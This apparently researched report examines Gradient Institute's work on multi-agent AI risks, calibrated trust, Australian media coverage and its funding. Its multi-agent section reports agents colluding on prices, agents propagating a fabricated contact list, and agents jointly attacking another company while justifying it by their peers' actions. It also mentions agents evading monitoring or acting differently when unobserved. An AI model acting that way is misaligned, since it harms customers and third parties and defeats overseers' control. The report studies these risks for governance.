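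Gradient Institute is usually careful when it describes AI agents in human terms. Reid and colleagues state that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. The institute's announcement of their report, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*, is looser and invites readers to think of agents as "digital co-workers". That encourages the kind of trust people extend to colleagues, which the institute warns elsewhere may not carry over to agents.

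### Agents that belong to different organisations

The report by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, was the first publication of Australia's AI Safety Institute. It sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. The examples below come from a detailed summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

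| Tier | Who controls the agents | Example of a failure | Some possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | A false belief spreads through the group | Fixed message formats, varied models, restore points |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Pricing agents drift into collusion | Shared monitoring, automatic circuit breakers |
| Open environments | No central authority | One agent poses as many | Verified identities, limits on each agent's tools |

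Each tier inherits the problems of the one before. The first tier's example comes from a public experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

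In the second tier, the agents' owners want different things. Suppose two companies use AI agents to price the same item. One agent raises its price by $1, and the other does the same instead of undercutting it. Each agent learns that increases are safe and raises the price again. Customers pay more, although neither company asked for collusion and the agents never exchanged a message. A monitor that sees only one company's agent would detect nothing unusual, so the participants need to pool their data.

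The report also suggests monitoring the agents' written reasoning, but Newport's warning that such text can mislead applies here too. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

An organisation that sends agents onto the open internet can either restrict what they do, which makes them safer but less useful, or let them deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs identity registers and reputation systems that mostly do not exist yet.

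The department's summary says that multi-agent systems pose "an entirely new set of risks", but also says that none of the failures is entirely new. The second statement is more accurate. Cartels and fake reviews are old problems, and agents make them faster, larger and harder for people to catch in time.

The OpenAI incident fits awkwardly into the tiers. One company ran all the agents, which would make it a case of singular governance, where the summary's main concern is whether an organisation's agents work well together. In this incident, the agents' effective cooperation was the problem, and the victim was another company. The tiers show who has the power to act, but an organisation with full power over its agents may still fail to monitor them. The report lists agents that evade monitoring among its concerns, but a reader who used the tiers as a quick guide might look for that danger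 in the wrong place.

The agents may also have encouraged one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reproduces the reasoning of an agent that justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face by saying that its peers were doing the same. Given Newport's warning, this evidence is only suggestive.

An independent experiment supports the institute's claim that examining each agent separately is not enough. Researchers at three European universities found that groups built from the same model and doing the same task could reach opposite outcomes only because one group was larger, according to *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests* from City St George's. A company that plans to deploy a thousand agents therefore can't rely on a test of ten.

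The report identifies the gaps that no existing organisation can close and leaves governments to decide what to do about them. Unlike the institute's 2023 and 2025 submissions, it makes no policy recommendations.

### Calibrated trust

Gradient Institute describes its work as helping people build calibrated trust in AI, meaning trust proportionate to the evidence. Too much trust creates risk, and too little holds back AI's potential. Hardly anyone would disagree, so the idea is useful only when someone specifies what the evidence is.

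The institute chose trust in AI agents as the topic of its first Gradient Gathering, a public discussion evening scheduled for 29 April 2026. The invitation, *Trust, AI Agents, and Us*, says that people who delegate work to other people rely on professional standards, legal liability, regulation and reputation. They also rely on a shared human nature, which helps them judge competence and intent. AI agents reason and fail differently from people, so these grounds for trust may not apply to them.

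Tests can replace some of those grounds. The company with three AI reviewers could plant 100 known errors in its contracts and count how many all three miss. It should expect none if the reviewers' misses are independent, about five if half of the misses are shared, and ten if all three miss the same errors. The test takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the reviewers may all miss other kinds.

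A clean record is also evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. If an agent completes 300 representative tasks without a serious failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. How much evidence is enough also depends on the stakes, which the institute's definition leaves out. A 1% failure rate may be fine for drafting emails but unacceptable for making payments.

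Some findings should reduce trust. *Scaling Sameness* treats unanimous agreement on a novel or ambiguous question as a possible warning. The August report recommends honeypot evaluations, which check whether agents behave differently when told that nobody is monitoring them. If they do, their good behaviour under observation is much weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

Evidence also goes out of date. Gradient Institute's *Your June 2026 Gradient Brief* (2026) cites METR's finding that the length of task an agent can reliably complete doubles about every seven months, and Anthropic data suggesting four months. At those rates, agents can take on tasks three to eight times as long after a year, and tests from the start of that year provide little evidence about the longer tasks.

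In the June issue, the institute is sceptical of general assurances that humans oversee AI agents. AI now writes as much as 80% of some software. Researchers distinguish at least eight meanings of "human in the loop", each giving the person a different amount of authority, so a company that uses the phrase has not said whether a person can stop the agent in time.

The same issue also raises the question of whether users can trust that a model will remain available, which no test of the model can settle. Five days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a US government directive required it to withdraw the model from non-US nationals, and the company withdrew it from everyone. The institute advised Australian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to plan for losing access to models controlled overseas.

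Some of the institute's recent events have been more philosophical. It announced a Gathering for 8 October 2026 with Italy's consulate in Sydney and embassy in Canberra. *A Gradient Gathering on AI Ethics* lists the speakers as Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised Pope Francis on AI, and Simon Longstaff, who heads The Ethics Centre in Sydney. An accompanying article, *What Is AI Asking of Us?*, begins with a legend about Saint Francis of Assisi. A wolf was killing people in the town of Gubbio, and Francis went out to speak with it instead of hunting it. They agreed that the townspeople would feed the wolf if it stopped harming them.

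The legend is limited as a picture of calibrated trust. The townspeople knew what the wolf wanted and could see every day whether it was keeping its side of the deal, while people who rely on AI agents often know neither. The institute has since announced a conversation between Bengio and Caetano on a harder version of the problem, in which AI systems build other AI systems and someone has to decide whether to believe a claim that the new systems are safe.

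## How have Australian media reported the institute's views?

In reporting on Caetano and Simpson-Young, Australian journalists' main faults have been dropping qualifications that an argument depended on and seldom mentioning who funds the institute. There is little sign that they have misquoted either person. Gradient Institute's own list of articles is a poor guide to either fault because its staff choose what to include. The list has the Australian Financial Review's May 2023 story on compute, but not two other Australian stories from the same few weeks that featured Caetano.

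### The 2021 article and its copies

The Conversation published Caetano and Simpson-Young's article on algorithmic bias on 13 January 2021. It lets other sites republish its articles for free if they credit the source and don't change the text, and the article spread mainly in this way. Tech Xplore, a science news site, ran it the next day as *Artificial intelligence can deepen social inequality* (2021), and CSIRO listed that copy on a page for its alumni. The University of Sydney ran the article on its Sydney Business Insights site. Gradient Institute's own page, *Preventing AI from deepening social inequality*, gives the opening paragraphs and a link.

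These copies carried the authors' own words, which prevented distortion by a reporter but also meant that no reporter asked, for example, who would bear the cost of a lower loan threshold for one group. The Sydney Business Insights copy credits The Conversation and lists Caetano's academic posts, but it does not mention the institute's funding or that the university co-founded it.

ELE Times, an Indian electronics site, changed the article more. Its version, *Artificial intelligence can deepen social inequality*, carries a staff byline and omits the paragraphs that named Gradient Institute and its partners. It also omits the explanation that the findings came from a simulated retailer with fictional customers. The five corrections still follow the words "Based on the results", although the text no longer describes any results. A reader would assume the advice was ELE Times' own and could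 not know how limited the evidence was.

### One talk, three stories

The Australian Financial Review covered Caetano's talk at the ChatLLM23 conference under the headline "Watch for 'bad actors' in AI power struggle, regulators urged". Caetano used the phrase "bad actor" when he described what someone with $100 million could build. The headline does not explicitly mention computing power, which was the point of the talk, but the story's first sentence does, and the reporter quotes Caetano at length on the need to govern compute.

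Caetano was worried about power without accountability, which even a law-abiding company could have, but the headline alone suggests he was warning about criminals. Gradient Institute evidently did not mind this emphasis, since it reproduced the whole story and repeated "bad actors" in its one-line summary. The reporter could have pressed Caetano on his remark that "everyone can start to do these things", which is hard to reconcile with a price of $100 million.

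The story also reports that Didar Zowghi, who led work on diversity and inclusion at CSIRO's National AI Centre, wanted the AI industry to have something like aviation's "black box". What she described is closer to a crash investigation than to a flight recorder. Investigators would catalogue cases in which AI had led to discrimination, find the causes and publish them so that others could avoid the same mistakes.

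This would work well for frequent harms that people can learn from, such as a bank's unfair refusals, but badly for the danger Caetano described, because the first incident might be the catastrophe. The Australian Financial Review presented both ideas as advice to regulators without pointing out that they address different risks.

Two other outlets stressed a new regulator. Brookes reported in *Australian experts want AI regulator, investigation of failures*, for the technology policy site InnovationAus, that experts wanted global policy, a dedicated national regulator and a "black box" approach to failures. At LinkedIn News Australia, McCarthy quoted Caetano as wanting the government to empower the regulators of each industry and also to create "AI dedicated agencies", as it had for finance and health. Of these two proposals, the InnovationAus headline includes only the second. The institute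 asked for both in its July 2023 submission.

All three stories almost certainly draw on the same event. The Australian Financial Review names ChatLLM23, and its organiser, Bec Johnson, commented under McCarthy's post that Caetano had spoken there. Brookes does not name an event in the opening paragraphs, but the story mentions both Caetano and a "black box" proposal, and the LinkedIn post displayed its headline. The three stories therefore show that one talk attracted attention, not that Caetano made the case three times. Johnson added that the conference had more than 34 speakers and many other important messages.

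The LinkedIn and InnovationAus stories also blurred the distinction between training a model and using one, on which Caetano's argument depends. Caetano was talking about people who train their own models. Brookes, however, wrote that public access to tools like ChatGPT was giving more people disruptive powers, and McCarthy wrote that ChatGPT's release had put AI into the hands of "bad actors". A regulator that monitors compute might notice someone training a $100 million model, but it would learn nothing about someone typing a request into ChatGPT. The LinkedIn post does not mention compute.

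Neither the Australian Financial Review nor LinkedIn News quoted anyone who disagreed with Caetano. The objections came from commenters on the LinkedIn post. One executive argued that Australia could safely wait, because Qantas began flying overseas in 1935 and the Civil Aviation Authority was not created until 1988. But other bodies had regulated civil aviation in Australia since the early 1920s, so the example does not support the argument. Another commenter wanted the government to update the Privacy Act before writing AI-specific law, which is close to the institute's advice on application risk.

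### Was the Pause Letter misreported?

Simpson-Young said on the Tech Mirror podcast in October 2023 that the Pause Letter "was misreported quite a bit". Gradient Institute's summary of the episode includes no examples. The letter, which You On AI reproduces, applied the six-month pause only to training models more powerful than GPT-4 and stated that this "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". Companies could have kept selling and improving their existing systems.

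A short and accurate version was possible. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, gives the threshold and the six months in one sentence. Australian reports varied:

- The headline of InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* is exact, and so is its first sentence. The next paragraph calls the demand a "pause on generative AI development" until people understand the risks better, which is much broader and has no time limit.
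- Business News Australia's *Musk, Wozniak, tech leaders sign open letter calling for pause* refers to "AI development" in its full headline, but correctly says in the first sentence that the pause was on training "giant" systems for at least six months.
- Braue (2023), in *Experts demand time-out in AI race*, reported the letter for Information Age. The subheading says that experts warned "out-of-control" development threatens civilisation. The letter did call the race out of control, but it raised the loss of civilisation as a question.
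- Lu (2023), in *Open Letter Calls for Pause on AI Development*, introduced a radio story for The Wire, a current affairs program. The written summary mentions neither GPT-4 nor the six months.

The radio summary is the clearest support for Simpson-Young's complaint. Caetano was one of the two guests, and listeners may have heard a fuller explanation from him, but anyone who read only the web page would think that he and the other signatories wanted AI development to stop. The page also says that more than 50,000 people had signed, while later counts were about 30,000. The higher number may have included signatures that the organisers had not yet checked.

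The headlines also commonly featured Elon Musk. Research Career's *Musk joins AI warning* put him first even though the letter's signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell, whose views on AI carry more scientific weight. Overseas, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* originally called the Musk Foundation the primary donor to the Future of Life Institute, which Reuters had to correct to a major donor. The same story describes the letter as demanding a "pause in research", although its authors wanted more research on safety.

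Simpson-Young's claim therefore holds for headlines and summaries, which often described a pause on a few future models as a pause on AI. It is weaker for the stories themselves, most of which also gave the actual demand. These reports are too few to show how common the error was across the Australian press.

### The agents report in the trade press

The institute's 2025 report on groups of AI agents reached the public mainly through trade publications. KBI.Media's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents* (2025) reproduces the press release of 29 July. *Australian report warns of emerging risks in multi-agent AI* (Watson, 2025), published by IT Brief on the same day, follows the release closely and uses the same quotations in nearly the same order. SecurityBrief Australia also ran Watson's story, so counting articles would exaggerate how many journalists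 had looked at the report.

Everingham's InnovationAus article, *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*, condenses the release and keeps its main points. HCAMag's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments*, written for human resources managers, also quotes the report itself on how agents handle more varied situations but are often less reliable and harder to interpret. It adds a poll from SnapLogic, which sells software for building agents, in which 74% of Australian business leaders called AI agents a priority for the next 12 months.

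None of these articles includes an outside expert, who might have challenged the release's claim that groups of agents bring "entirely new failure modes". Watson slightly strengthens this exaggeration by calling the six failures "unique to multi-agent scenarios". The first failure on the list is a single unreliable agent that derails a long process, but any long process with a weak step has that problem.

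No coverage of the report by the ABC or Information Age has been found, and there is little sign that Guardian Australia, the Sydney Morning Herald or the newswire AAP covered it. In July 2026 the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall mentioned Gradient Institute in one sentence of an article in The Conversation, as a partner of the AI Safety Institute on multi-agent risks. The article, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), is mostly about whether the new body has enough money. Weatherall was a Gradient Institute fellow in 2020, when she and Caetano wrote a submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission.

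### Funders, clients and independence

The Australian Financial Review called the institute a "think tank" and Caetano one of the country's leading AI experts. McCarthy described him in almost the same words, and Tech Mirror's *Beyond the Pause* described the institute as an "independent, non-profit research institute". The institute describes itself in similar terms in *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, which says "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests".

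Gradient Institute has no shareholders and sells no AI products, but it depends on organisations with a stake in AI policy. Its *2025 Impact Report* says that the insurer IAG has given "significant financial grant support" since the beginning. According to the institute, IAG also bought Ambiata, which Caetano had co-founded, in 2014. The institute has advised Commonwealth Bank since 2021, and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, pays for its training of nonprofits and its AI literacy program.

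Other supporters have given money for single projects. Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* describes a technology studio's gift for three months of a PhD student's work on manipulation by language models. Gradient Institute's *Science-based clarity in an uncertain AI landscape* lists Telstra, Seek and the Reserve Bank among the organisations that trust the institute, but doesn't separate clients from donors and research partners. The institute is helping to deliver the Buy Australian AI Partnership, whose founding partners include the country's four biggest banks.

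| Organisation | Relationship | What the institute has said that affects it |
|---|---|---|
| IAG | Founding member and funder | Insurers can have good reasons to reject lawful data (2020) |
| Commonwealth Bank | Client | Lending models can discriminate (2021) |
| Google.org | Funder | Governments should regulate frontier models, which Google builds (2023) |
| Australian Government | Client | It should fund an expert AI body (2023 and 2025) |

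The first three rows support the institute's claim of independence. It has published arguments that could cost insurers, banks and Google money, and a captured organisation would probably have avoided those subjects. However, the table cannot show what the institute chose not to say. Its position on frontier regulation was also milder in 2025 than in 2023. Nothing indicates that funding caused the change, and the Productivity Commission's opposition to AI-specific rules is a simpler explanation.

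Gradient Institute campaigned for a national AI body through four submissions, a joint paper with the advocacy group Good Ancestors and a presentation in Canberra. After the government set up the AI Safety Institute, it commissioned Gradient Institute to produce the new body's first publication, the study by Reid and colleagues. Gradient Institute may well have been the best choice for the study, and its case for the new body was sound on the merits. But readers of that case would want to know about its financial interest in an organisation that later became a source of work.

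The impact report says that the institute works "at a deliberate distance from lobbying". That is true if lobbying means arguing for a paying client, but the same report presents the campaign as a success. It also says that the institute shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote in Gradient Institute's PDF version, that figure counts every guide "co-written or influenced" by the institute, but the footnote doesn't say how much influence was enough for a guide to be counted.

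In February 2024 Simpson-Young also joined the federal AI Expert Group, a temporary panel of 12 that advised on guardrails for high-risk AI (Gradient Institute, *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group*, 2024). Weatherall and the AI researcher Toby Walsh were also members. The 2023 stories could not have mentioned the appointment, and it had little bearing on the agents report. It would be relevant to a story about the institute's 2025 reply to the Productivity Commission, which wanted the government to pause work on those guardrails.

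The trade press disclosed the government's part in the agents report, in varying terms. The press release says the department "supported" the work, and Everingham says "backed". HCAMag calls the report "government-commissioned", which matches the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025). This is the most informative description because a commission means the government asked for the study, whereas support could mean a grant for a project the institute had chosen.

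None of the three articles mentions IAG or Commonwealth Bank, although employees of both reviewed drafts of the report. Both companies fund or hire the institute, and the impact report gives no dollar amounts to show how much the institute relies on them. Outside review can still improve a report, and companies that use AI know where it fails.
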